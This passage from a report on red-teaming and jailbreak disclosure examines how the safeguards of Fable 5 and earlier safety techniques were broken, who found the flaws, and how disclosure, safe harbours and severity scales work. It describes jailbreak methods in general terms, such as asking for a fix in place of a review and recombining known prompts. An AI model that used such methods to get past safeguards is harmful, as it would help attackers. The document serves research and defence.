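This is good evidence that the examples in the report gave attackers nothing new, but weaker evidence about the technique. The researchers had used known and planted vulnerabilities that weaker models could also find, so the test can't show whether the same request would have led Fable to bugs that only Fable can find. Anthropic also ran the comparison itself, and few outsiders had the report needed to repeat it.

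Whether Amazon found a flaw depends on which of Anthropic's claims is being tested. Anthropic had set the classifiers to block requests for finding vulnerabilities, even though many such requests are harmless. Amazon's researchers got the vulnerabilities anyway, so the classifiers missed something they were meant to stop. Anthropic calls this a minor jailbreak, meaning one that gets through requests in its safety margin, which are probably harmless but blocked as a precaution. The result doesn't contradict Anthropic's claim that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. The system card's phrase "extremely difficult" is harder to defend if the researchers only had to ask for a repair instead of a review.

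Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Moussouris had correctly warned that stopping the behaviour would hinder defenders, though she was wrong that nothing could stop it. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

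The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. It had been on sale for a little over three days and unavailable for almost three weeks. Anthropic opened a programme for reporting jailbreaks and began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others.

### What AISI found in Fable 5

In its 12 June statement, Anthropic named AISI among the testers and said that none had found a universal jailbreak. Two weeks later, CNAS wrote that AISI had developed a jailbreak for Fable 5 within hours. It worked at first in single-turn conversations, and within days AISI had extended it to agentic work, in which the model carries out a long task in many steps. CNAS cites Fable's system card for this account.

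The two accounts are compatible, because CNAS does not call this jailbreak universal. Its proposed scale for judging jailbreaks measures universality (how many kinds of request a method works on) separately from depth (how long it keeps working in a conversation). AISI's method had become deeper, but it may have worked only on a narrow set of requests. Anthropic calls a method "universal" if it unlocks a wide range of cyber abilities, and on 30 June it repeated that nobody had found such a method. CNAS gives no figure for the breadth of AISI's jailbreak, so it is unclear how close the institute came to a universal one.

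On this reading, Anthropic's statement was accurate but incomplete. A customer who relied on it would have learned that AISI had tested the safeguards, but not that AISI had got through them. The word "narrow" also described two different things that month: a simple request by Amazon's researchers and whatever AISI built. In *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) made no such distinctions and wrote simply that somebody had bypassed the restriction on cyberattacks within days. That is true of the restriction as Anthropic had set it, but it doesn't show how much an attacker would have gained.

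### A price for each model

In FAR.AI's July 2026 comparison, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, which puts the dispute in perspective. The researchers split known jailbreaks into components and used a program to recombine them into several hundred thousand prompts. They called an attack universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in one domain, and calculated how much an attacker with the same program would have to spend to find one.

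*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* puts the price of an attack that worked in every domain tested at $58 for Grok 4.5, and $24 for cyberattacks alone. Gemini 3.1 Pro also cost less than $300 to attack. The estimate for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is more than $14,000, at least 240 times the price for Grok. An attacker who only wants an answer can therefore use a less well-defended model, if it is capable enough.

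FAR.AI's definition of a universal jailbreak is easier to meet than the one in Anthropic's January tests, which required answers to all eight questions, so resisting attacks under it is somewhat more impressive. But the $14,000 is the price of one kind of search, in which an attacker with little skill recombines known methods. For some models, experts found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. FAR.AI also held some attacks back, and it describes the ranking as a floor and not a certificate of safety. It had some connection with Anthropic, one of the companies it ranked. Cunningham and colleagues thank it for testing earlier versions of Anthropic's classifiers.

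0DIN, Mozilla's bounty programme for AI flaws, uses a simpler measure. It tries every jailbreak in its catalogue on each new model and counts how many work. Hall (2026) reports in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* that 130 worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5.

The fall is large enough to suggest real progress against old jailbreaks, but this is a static test. The suspension also cut the Fable test short, so the true count may be higher. 0DIN doesn't report the size of its catalogue or how harmful the answers were, so its count of 11 cannot be converted to an attack success rate or compared with Anthropic's claim about universal jailbreaks. Hall, whose employer sells a scanner for such flaws, also blames Pliny's post for the government's order, but Anthropic, which had dealt with the government directly, and CNAS trace the order to the Amazon report.

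### Later models

Within a few months, Anthropic permitted the kind of request from Amazon's researchers that had helped to take a model off the market in June. In July, it gave Claude Opus 5 the same safeguards as Fable 5, except that users could look for vulnerabilities in source code. This was a smaller risk than it would have been for Fable, because Opus 5 was much worse than Mythos 5 at exploiting what it found. But Anthropic then allowed the same thing in Fable 5.1, whose underlying model was at least as capable as Mythos 5 at cyber tasks.

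AISI did not get to test Fable 5.1 before its release. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (2026) contrasts this with 2025, when Anthropic gave government researchers access to its systems at several stages, early safeguards and internal security information, and changed its defences in response to what they found. AISI can still test Fable 5.1 as a released product, but by then customers are already using it and someone else may have found a flaw first.

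## Who found the flaws, and what explains the pattern

The table lists twelve techniques with the earliest known public failure of each. In the last column, "university" means the finders held university posts, though a grant may have paid for the project.

| Technique | Claim | First failure | Delay | Finders | Access | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's refusals | Nov 2022 | By 1 Dec 2022 | Under a day | Users | Black-box | Nobody |
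| Truth probe without labels | Dec 2022 | July 2023 | 7 months | Academics (philosophers) | White-box | Grants and a fellowship |
| Maryland text watermark | Jan 2023 | March 2023 | 2 months | Academics | Black-box | University |
| Its later variants | June 2023 | Feb 2024 | 8 months | Academics | Black-box | University |
| Harry Potter unlearning | Oct 2023 | Feb 2024 | 4 months | Academics | White-box | University |
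| RMU unlearning | March 2024 | July 2024 | 4 months | Independent researchers | White-box | MATS fellowship |
| Circuit breakers | June 2024 | July 2024 | 1 month | Academics | White-box | University |
| Cygnet | June 2024 | Aug 2024 | 2 months | Scale AI and its paid testers | Black-box | Company |
| TAR (tamper resistance) | Aug 2024 | Dec 2024 | 4 months | Academics with Google staff | White-box | University and company |
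| Anthropic's first classifiers | Jan 2025 | Feb 2025 | Under a month | Contest entrants | Black-box | Prize money from Anthropic |
| Apollo's deception probes | Feb 2025 | 2026 | 11 months or more | State institute | White-box, with code | UK government |
| Meta SecAlign | July 2025 | Oct 2025 | 3 months | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and academics | Black-box | Companies and universities |

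The median delay between publishing a claim and publishing its flaw is about three and a half months, but finding the flaw can take far less time. Arditi and Chughtai published their note on RMU four months after the claim, but had spent only a few days on it. ChatGPT's users, who didn't have to write a paper, broke its safety features in less than a day, according to AI Incident Database's *Testing Ways to Bypass ChatGPT's Safety Features* (2022).

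The builders of ChatGPT, the Harry Potter model, RMU and TAR had already admitted some weakness of the kind that the finders later demonstrated, so a failure does not always contradict what the builders claimed.

### Two ways of counting

The simplest way to credit a finding is by the first author's employer or, where there was no paper, by who found it. By that count, academics found six of the twelve failures. The alternative is to credit every group that had at least one author on the work.

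The result also depends on what counts as one case. Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 defences in a single study, but only two of them, circuit breakers and Meta SecAlign, have rows above, and circuit breakers had already failed. In the second pair of columns below, each of the other ten counts as a separate case, assuming nobody had publicly broken it before.

| Finders | 12 rows, first author | 12 rows, any author | 22 rows, first author | 22 rows, any author |
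|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academics | 6 | at least 7 | 6 | at least 17 |
| Companies | 2 | 3 | 12 | 13 |
| Users and contest entrants | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Independent researchers | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| State institutes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Which authors we count hardly matters with twelve rows, but it reverses the answer with 22. Companies found most of the flaws if we count only first authors, but academics took part in more of the findings than anyone else. The reversal comes entirely from one paper, whose first author worked at OpenAI. Five of its 14 authors share the credit as main contributors, and they worked for five different organisations, one of them a university. If Florian Tramèr of ETH Zurich had been listed first, academics would lead every column.

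So "academics find the flaws" and "companies find the flaws" are both defensible, and anyone who uses either claim to argue for funding should show how they counted.

### What the table leaves out

No insider leads any of the twelve rows. This is partly because the table includes only techniques that were publicly claimed to work before they were publicly shown to fail. For example, Google's staff found serious faults in a basic probe for Gemini, but the probe isn't included because Google had never publicly claimed that it worked.

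Companies also keep results to themselves, sometimes for good reasons. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) point out that some research on attacks is safer unpublished, because it would teach attackers how to defeat a safeguard in use. Their other reasons for not publishing are commercial secrecy, national security and the trouble of writing a paper.

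There are also less creditable reasons. A former OpenAI employee told the journalist Celia Ford, for Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* (December 2025), that policy, communications and legal staff combed through drafts for anything unflattering, and that researchers avoid projects they do not expect to get cleared. This is one anonymous account of one company. Finke, in *how much of ai labs research is safety*, passes on similar complaints from safety researchers at Google DeepMind, where people apparently find it harder to get permission to publish. Yet DeepMind has published more flaws in its own probes than any other company has, so this difficulty evidently does not always prevent publication.

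Almost no information is available about some developers. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not respond when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, surveyed nine companies for its 2026 safety ratings, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

The table also leaves out disputed cases. Four could reasonably have been included: the hobbyist's tool against Google's SynthID, Pliny's screenshots of Fable 5, Amazon's report on the same model, and FAR.AI's test of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which measured something other than what Moonshot had claimed. Including them would add two hobbyists, a company and a non-profit, and reduce the academics' share from six of 12 to six of 16. A strict standard of proof affects hobbyists most, because they seldom have the means to meet it.

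The table includes only safety techniques that failed, so it cannot show how often they fail. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues write in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) that later evaluations found flaws in most improvised defences. But researchers tend to re-test defences that are well known or look suspicious, and a defence that nobody attacks keeps its good score. Some defences do survive re-testing, as adversarial training did in 2018.

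### Access

Nine of the twelve techniques came with public weights or code, or ran on models that anyone could download. Academics led the re-tests of six of those nine. The other three (ChatGPT, Cygnet and Anthropic's classifiers) ran only on their owners' systems, and users, paid testers and contest entrants found their flaws. This is the clearest pattern in the table, and we would expect it if people attack whatever they can access.

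Casper and colleagues explain why a tester's access to a model matters. A tester who sees only outputs can try just a tiny share of the possible inputs and has to guess which ones matter. If the developer knows the test questions, it can change how the model answers them without repairing the underlying fault. A tester who sees only outputs also learns little about the cause of any failure they find. The developer can train the model on the bad examples, but this may leave the fault in place.

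They also value outside-the-box access, to code, data and documents, which is what let the UK institute correct the result for Apollo's probes.

Another example from Casper and colleagues is less convincing. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model flatters users by adapting to their politics. A black-box tester can only collect conversations and look for flattery. With white-box access, the auditor could train a classifier to read the user's politics from the model's activations. If the classifier failed, they would take this as stronger evidence that the model does not adapt. But RMU passed a test of this kind, and other people later recovered most of the knowledge it had removed.

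Three of the six white-box findings, those on the truth probe, TAR and Apollo's probes, needed deep access. They concern activations or retraining, so nobody could have tested them properly through a chat window. For the other three, people later achieved at least part of the same result with prompts alone. Paid testers broke circuit breakers in conversation and recovered some of the knowledge RMU had removed, and one person with an old iMac found that the model that had supposedly forgotten Harry Potter still knew about him.

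*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box testing on related grounds. It treats black-box access as the minimum for any useful audit and argues that the results reflect how the system behaves in practice, whereas a white-box attack may exploit something no customer could reach. The two positions are compatible because a successful black-box attack is strong evidence of a flaw, but failing to find one this way is weak evidence that none exists.

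Access determines who can look for flaws, but something else must explain who chooses to. Companies can use open weights too, so Microsoft or Google could have re-tested the Harry Potter model or circuit breakers as easily as two academics in Munich did. Academics can also attack hosted models, as the Berkeley team did with GPT-4 and Claude, though a company may ban them for it.

### Incentives

The usual explanation is that builders need their claims to hold, while academics can publish a paper by overturning one and hobbyists can gain an audience. Casper and colleagues apply the same reasoning to access, arguing that unless the law requires otherwise, developers have strong reasons to limit what outside auditors can see. They cite Google, which told the European Union in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than direct access to its source code.

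The safety research that companies publish fits this account fairly well. Delaney and colleagues sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Thirty-one were about making better use of human feedback, which also makes a chatbot more pleasant to use. Ten were about robustness, which covers resistance to attack, and two were about unlearning.

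*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,178 safety and reliability papers from five companies and six American universities. Corporate research increasingly concentrated on alignment and pre-release testing, while attention to problems that appear once a product is in use declined. That would leave others to find such problems, as journalists and fact-checkers did when they caught Google's watermark detector giving contradictory answers.

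Both surveys have limits here. A paper about robustness may present a new defence or break an old one, and the incentive argument is only about papers that break defences. Delaney and colleagues also counted a paper as a company's if it appeared on the company's website or if the first author worked there. That rule can miss joint work such as the 2023 paper on automated jailbreaks, which had Google DeepMind staff among its authors but a first author from Carnegie Mellon.

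Academics overclaim too, which is a harder problem for this explanation. The truth probe and both versions of the Maryland watermark came from university researchers, who had no product to protect. But they did have papers to publish, and they could publish a new defence as well as an attack that breaks one. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues blame the field's habit of optimising a target metric without strict, standardised evaluation, which rewards defences that only seem to work. On this view, whether people are testing their own method or somebody else's matters much more than who employs them.

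Several builders helped their critics, which also suggests there was little cover-up. The circuit breaker team helped the Munich academics, Azaria and Mitchell gave the philosophers their code and data, and Eldan advised one of the groups that re-tested his Harry Potter model. Builders who expected criticism to hurt them would have been unlikely to do this. They probably believed their results and had stopped looking for reasons to doubt them.

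Status doesn't explain most hobbyists' efforts either. Shen and colleagues found that 79% of the accounts that shared a jailbreak did so only once, which is unlikely to build a reputation. The people Inie's team interviewed mostly talked about curiosity and fun.

### Numbers and variety

Perhaps outsiders find more flaws simply because they outnumber insiders. If each tester has a 0.5% chance of finding a particular flaw, five testers have about a 2.5% chance between them, and 500 have about a 92% chance. A company with five testers could not close that gap by hiring slightly better ones.

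The calculation assumes that the testers work independently. Five hundred people who all try the same trick will find little more than one person would, so variety matters as much as numbers. The early jailbreakers were a varied group, from penetration testers to artists. Reddit's forum for ChatGPT jailbreaks drew 12,800 members in six months.

The figures from Shen and colleagues show roughly how the work divides within such a crowd. The 632 accounts that shared only one jailbreak supplied up to 45% of the 1,405 collected. The 28 accounts that kept sharing them for more than 100 days made up 3.5% of all accounts and supplied about 18% of the jailbreaks. These 28 accounts contributed far more than their share, but most of the jailbreaks came from elsewhere.

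Crowds are well suited to finding flaws in hosted models. Users broke ChatGPT in a day, a few hundred entrants beat Anthropic's demonstration in a week, and participants in Nasr and colleagues' contest beat every challenge.

The explanation fits poorly outside the hosted models. Two philosophers broke the truth probe, two academics re-tested circuit breakers, two MATS participants re-tested RMU, and three people at ETH Zurich automated the forging of watermarks. Even for hosted models, having many testers does not guarantee success. None of the 183 active testers in Anthropic's first bounty found a universal jailbreak in two months.

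The difference probably lies in how a tester learns whether an attempt has worked. A chatbot answers within seconds, so a beginner can try something else straight away. But a tester can only discover that a truth probe has learned to recognise the word "not" by first suspecting it and then designing a test.

### Specialist skill

That suggests that skill matters, and a few researchers do appear repeatedly. Ten of the twelve rows rest on a published study or a technical note, and Leo Schwinn or Nicholas Carlini took part in four of those ten. Carlini also worked on all three re-tests of image defences and on the automated jailbreak of 2023. If so few people account for so much of the record, how much adversarial review gets done could depend on what a dozen researchers choose to work on next year.

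Some of this concentration is an illusion, because well-known critics pick well-known defences and people read their results. Confirm Labs, a small independent group, published *Breaking Circuit Breakers* at about the same time as Schwinn and Geisler published their paper, so that row could almost as fairly be credited to independent researchers.

Not every finder had special training in attacks, either. Levinstein and Herrmann applied a philosopher's knowledge of belief and negation to the truth probe, and the test that followed needed no clever optimisation.

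Zou and colleagues were skilled at attacking models, but their circuit breakers defence still failed. AI agents can now write attack programs that beat the best published ones. So the scarce skill seems to be working out what a particular defence must assume and thinking of a case where that assumption is false.

Access and the type of technique explain most of the pattern in the table. Crowds tend to find the flaws in hosted chatbots, while flaws in methods that work inside an open model tend to be found by small teams that understand the method. Incentives help explain why builders so rarely find the flaws in their own techniques, but not which outsiders will find them.

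### Where the researchers work

If a small number of people do the difficult re-testing, it matters who employs them. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) has the best evidence on AI researchers in general. It linked publication records to US Census employment data and followed 42,000 AI researchers over two decades.

Between 2001 and 2019, the share of these researchers working in industry rose from 48% to 68%, while industry's share of AI papers rose only from 27% to 32%. If each paper came from either industry or academia, but not both, the average industry researcher wrote about 40% as many papers as the average academic in 2001 and about 22% as many in 2019.

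Higher pay explains much of the movement from universities to industry. Between 2001 and 2021, pay for the top 1% in industry rose from $595,000 to $1.94 million a year, adjusted for inflation, while top academic pay rose from $301,000 to $392,000. Researchers who left universities for good later published 65% fewer papers a year and obtained 530% more patents.

Jurowetzki and colleagues (2025) found in *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* that young, highly cited scholars from leading institutions were the most likely to leave academia, and that their work then tended to become less novel and less influential. Schneier on Security's *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"* (2026) argues that the outflow threatens one of universities' distinct roles, providing independent criticism.

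The table is consistent with this worry. Academics led the re-tests of six of the nine techniques announced before 2025, but none of the three announced since. However, three cases are very few, and one of them was a company's own contest. The employment data end before ChatGPT's release, cover only the United States and include every kind of AI research, so they cannot show what has happened to adversarial review in particular.

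Carlini and Milad Nasr kept publishing re-tests after moving between companies, and they wrote the largest one with staff from three competing laboratories. A company that lets its best attackers publish may produce more public criticism than a university that cannot afford the computers. Outsiders have no assurance that this will continue, however, because an employer can withdraw permission to publish, which a tenured professor does not need.

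### Is AI safety too cut off from academia?

Some safety researchers have left universities for non-profits and fellowships instead of companies. Ford argues that this separation from universities weakens criticism in a different way. She says the field has built its own system of training, funding and publishing, concentrated in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, where colleagues are often also friends, housemates or partners. Much of the work appears without formal peer review, on preprint servers or on LessWrong, an internet forum. She warns that people in such a small circle can mistake groupthink for truth, and that a few ideas can come to dominate the field's research.

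Funding is concentrated as well. One funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024, and a small circle of like-minded donors supports programmes such as MATS. Coefficient Giving is the main funder of Transformer, which discloses this in the article.

Ford also gives the case for the separation. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, told her that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and that three months at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. Peer review in computer science is also in poor shape, and overworked reviewers are handing the job to chatbots.

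Some readers who commented under the article on Transformer's website thought the criticism was out of date. One said that many kinds of organisations now do safety research, including companies, state institutes, start-ups and universities, and doubted that academia would do better in a fair comparison. Another wrote that most MATS participants publish at a major conference, and that the UK institute had offered £15 million in grants and could fund only half the projects it wanted to. Others agreed with Ford, including one who runs a safety programme and thinks the field spends too little time checking its own assumptions. The commenters offered little evidence for either view.

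The table allows a modest test of whether insularity protects techniques from criticism. If it does, techniques from inside the safety community should last longer than others before someone finds a flaw. Apollo's probes did last longest, but RMU lasted four months, the same as Microsoft's Harry Potter model, and circuit breakers, which also came largely from inside the community, lasted about one month.

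Some of the criticism also came from people within the safety community or was funded by it. MATS participants were the first to criticize RMU, and academics in Zurich and Princeton then took the work further. Two philosophers at ordinary universities, partly funded by Open Philanthropy, found flaws in the truth probe. In both cases the criticism drew on the safety community and on academia, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the two have stopped talking to each other.

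## Reporting a flaw: legal risk and disclosure

Academics who re-test an open-weight model can often work with its builders and then publish. Someone who gets past the safeguards of a commercial chatbot has a harder time, because doing so usually breaks the company's terms of service and the company may offer no proper way to report the result.

### A jailbreak found by accident

In September 2025, Rich Barton-Cooper was working at MATS on ways to monitor AI agents and realised that part of the project might also work as a jailbreak. Barton-Cooper tried it on four leading models, and within days it had worked on three of them for many kinds of harmful request. Barton-Cooper then had to work out whom to tell about it.

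Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, describe one of the reports that followed. In October, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, the developer of Grok, at the company's address for reporting problems with its models. The email included screenshots of several extremely harmful answers, one of them about building a chemical weapon, with the dangerous details removed. Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply.

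Later Grok models resisted this jailbreak much better, but Barton-Cooper could not confirm whether the company had acted on the report or improved its safeguards for other reasons. In 2026 Barton-Cooper published the test results with only a general description of the jailbreak and offered a fuller account privately to developers and state institutes.

Even well-connected researchers cannot ensure that companies fix the flaws they report. FAR.AI, run by Adam Gleave, tests models for many developers before release. Companies listen to its findings, but they dispute how serious the flaws are, set their own timetable for repairs and do not promise to act.

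In a talk called *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*, Longpre (2025) said that people who find a flaw tend to keep quiet, email one company or post it on social media. The hobbyist Pliny the Liberator posted screenshots from Fable 5 in June 2026, but in July claimed a universal jailbreak and withheld it. Withholding a working method keeps it away from criminals, but outsiders then can't test the claim, and the developer doesn't know what to fix unless the finder tells it.

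### Terms of service, bans and the law

Most safety testing involves trying to get answers that a company's rules forbid, so a company can ban researchers under the same terms it uses to ban criminals. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) examined the policies of seven AI companies and found evidence of an appeals process at only three: OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney.

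They knew of accounts suspended during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, but withheld most of the details to protect the people involved. One case already public was that of Reid Southen, an artist and co-author of the paper, who had shown that Midjourney's image generator had what he and a colleague called a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning and blocked payment cards and email addresses. Replacing the accounts soon cost hundreds of dollars.

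A ban can also stop a researcher's other projects that depend on the same account. Longpre and colleagues report that some people therefore delay their work or choose milder topics. They acknowledge that this comes from informal conversations with people who had gone ahead with safety research, so nobody knows how many others the rules deterred altogether.

Two American laws add to the risk. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a company sue someone who uses a computer without authorisation or beyond what the owner authorised. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act lets it sue someone who bypasses a technical lock on copyrighted material. Some violations of either law are also crimes. How the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act applies to attacks on AI models is legally complicated. The evidence in the 2024 paper is stronger for bans than for lawsuits. Its example from generative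 AI is OpenAI's argument, in response to a lawsuit by the New York Times, that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

In 2022 the US Justice Department announced that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. The policy does not prevent civil lawsuits. It also does not necessarily apply to all AI research, as Ilona Cohen, the chief legal officer of the bounty firm HackerOne, says in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. The department defines good-faith security research as testing for "a security flaw or vulnerability", and a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice may not have one.

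No company can waive criminal law, and this matters most for sexual images of children. Possessing such images can be a crime even if a researcher made them only to prove that a generator's safeguards fail. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 flaw-reporting systems and found that only one gave guidance on this.

### What a safe harbour would promise

A safe harbour is a company's promise not to sue or ban people who test its systems in good faith. The 2024 proposal splits it into a legal part and a technical part.

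In the legal part, the company agrees not to sue under the copyright act and treats the testing as authorised under the computer-misuse law. It waives any terms of service that forbid the research and, if somebody else sues the researcher, says publicly that the researcher acted in good faith. In the technical part, the company tries not to penalise researchers' accounts, lets them appeal, and restores accounts it suspended by mistake. It also lets independent reviewers consider requests for access.

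Under a safe harbour, researchers must report flaws promptly, avoid harming users and leave other people's data alone. They must also keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Longpre and colleagues argue that a safe harbour would not make malicious use easier, because anyone who breaks these rules loses the protection.

The technical part, protecting researchers from bans, is harder to deliver because a researcher and a criminal may send the same messages. One solution is for universities or non-profits to approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse. This would suit an academic better than a hobbyist with no institution to vouch for them. The other is an independent appeal after a ban, which is open to anyone but leaves innocent researchers locked out until it is decided.

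The most important condition is that the company must not be the only judge of good faith. Otherwise it could withdraw the protection from anyone whose findings it disliked. Meta and Anthropic both kept that power in 2024.

The idea came from campaigns to protect people who study social media platforms, as Nadine Farid Johnson of the Knight First Amendment Institute explains. After reading a draft of the 2024 proposal, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "academic model safety research", though the authors thought the scope was still somewhat unclear. But Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection.

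### One report for several companies

A finder with legal protection still needs to know where to send a report, and a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others. In March 2025 Longpre and 33 co-authors proposed a solution in a paper with the same title as his talk. Longpre and Appel summarise the proposal in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*.

The paper provides a standard form on which a finder states which system has the flaw, when it appeared, how to reproduce it and which policy it violates. For harmful answers, the finder should also state how often they appear, since a single bad answer could be a rare accident. The form would go to a new Disclosure Coordination Center, which would pass it to every affected developer, hosting service, app maker and government agency, and eventually to the public. The paper also provides legal wording for companies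 to adopt, and recommends that governments favour systems that outsiders have tested when they buy AI.

The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has handled reports of software security flaws since 1988. It takes reports, coordinates repairs among the affected companies and then publishes an advisory, so no single company can suppress a finding indefinitely.

FLARE-AI, released in mid-2026, is a working version of the standard form. Its developers first consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Their survey of 12 existing reporting systems shows why a common form might help. The number of fields ranged from seven to 53. Three systems allowed anonymous reports, nine allowed public disclosure and eight coordinated with other organisations. Many researchers the developers spoke to did not know some of these systems existed.

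FLARE-AI has six required questions and up to 30 in total. Finders can keep the finished report to themselves or have the tool send it to the developers, agencies and databases they choose. The tool does not store reports centrally by default, because a collection of unrepaired flaws would attract attackers. Sending a report to many recipients carries a similar risk if access is badly controlled. Longpre and colleagues (2026) leave for future work whether the tool leads to more reports or faster repairs. The tool also depends on companies choosing to respond.

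### What companies accept

In August 2026 Barton-Cooper and Gleave compared the routes that the main developers offered for reporting flaws. The table combines their findings with Anthropic's published policy from May.

| Company | Where an outsider can report a jailbreak | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Bounty for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Applicants need approval and must sign a confidentiality agreement |
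| Anthropic | A similar bounty; an open channel for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5; an email address for other jailbreaks | The bounty is confidential, and the cyber channel is unpaid |
| Google | Feedback buttons and a legal complaint form in its products | No place to describe the method and no promise of action |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | An email address | Barton-Cooper's report received only an automated reply |
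| Meta | No route in its disclosure programme | The programme excludes jailbreaks |

Anthropic's confidentiality agreement covers even flaws the company has already fixed, unless it expressly consents to disclosure, and OpenAI's covers every prompt, answer, finding and message. Neither clearly allows a finder to warn another company whose model has the same flaw. Katie Moussouris, who reviewed the Amazon report on Fable 5, asks why anyone would sign such an agreement just to tell a company about a flaw.

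Anthropic's channel for cyber jailbreaks is much more open. Anyone can submit a report without signing an agreement, and they can tell other affected companies and publish at a time agreed with Anthropic. The company set up the channel after the government's order took Fable 5 off the market. Barton-Cooper and Gleave infer that outside pressure, not the severity of the risk, explains why cyber reports get better treatment than reports about biological weapons. The timing supports their inference, although this is only one case.

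They also write that someone outside the bounty has nowhere safe to report a jailbreak involving such weapons. Whether this is true of Anthropic depends partly on what "safe" means. Its May 2026 bounty policy gives an address for reporting jailbreaks but puts them outside the programme's scope, so it is unclear whether the programme's safe harbour protects the sender. The safe harbour also still depends on Anthropic's "sole determination" of good faith, the power that Longpre and colleagues objected to two years earlier.

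In January, HackerOne (2026) offered companies a ready-made alternative, the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor. Companies that adopt it promise not to sue, to relax their terms of service in limited ways and to support researchers whom others sue. The announced commitments are close to the legal part of the 2024 proposal but do not include appeals against account bans. Anthropic is a HackerOne customer, but in May the AI safe harbour entry in its bounty record was blank. That may mean only that nobody had filled it in, but it is not evidence that Anthropic had adopted the safe harbour.

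Google says it keeps jailbreaks out of its disclosure programme because fixing them takes "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. Anthropic's quick repair after the Amazon report partly supports them, although the repair also blocked more harmless requests.

Companies may also leave reports of flaws unanswered because they fear lawsuits. Legal scholars have warned that a written record that a company knew of a danger could help someone prove negligence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest this as a possible motive but have no direct evidence that it explains any particular unanswered message.

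They ask developers for four changes that need no new institution:

1. Confidentiality agreements should cover harmful answers and full prompts, but let finders describe their work in general terms after a repair or an agreed delay. Finders should also be free to tell governments and other affected companies.
2. Companies should publish the criteria they use to grade jailbreaks, and ideally let an independent expert hear appeals.
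3. Reporting channels should stay open all year and cover all the most dangerous subjects.
4. Companies should regularly share jailbreaks and repairs with one another. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, already has an agreement for this, but the public cannot see how much its members use it.

In the longer term, they want an independent clearing house that would grade reports, notify every affected company at once, pay finders and publish how long each repair took. Both authors work for organisations that train or employ people who test models, so they know the problem at first hand, but their colleagues would also benefit from their proposals.

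### Grading a report

A company that receives many reports has to decide which to deal with first. In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

The scale adds up scores on four axes. Capability gain is how much more an attacker can do with the jailbreak than with tools already available, and breadth is how many kinds of attack it helps with. Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack. Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the jailbreak. The total sets a minimum level, which graders can raise, for example if no repair is likely soon, but not lower.

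A week earlier, CNAS had proposed four axes of its own for the US government to use. They are universality, depth, what a jailbreak "unlocks" (how dangerous the answers are), and diffusion (how many people can obtain or reproduce the jailbreak).

Suppose someone reports a prompt that makes a model carry out many kinds of cyberattack as well as an expert would. The prompt is already on a public forum, a beginner can use it, and it keeps working through long automated tasks. The two systems would grade it like this.

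| Question | Anthropic's draft | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| What does an attacker gain? | Capability gain: 4, the maximum | Unlocks: severe harm otherwise out of reach |
| How many requests does it work on? | Breadth: maximum | Universality: many requests in one domain |
| How long does it keep working? | No separate axis | Depth: long agentic tasks |
| How easy is it to use? | Ease of weaponisation: maximum | No separate axis |
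| Who can get it? | Discoverability: maximum | Diffusion: prompt published openly |
| Result | CJS-4 | No total; officials weigh the four together |

This agrees with one of Anthropic's own examples. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the company assigned a rating of CJS-4 to a publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks.

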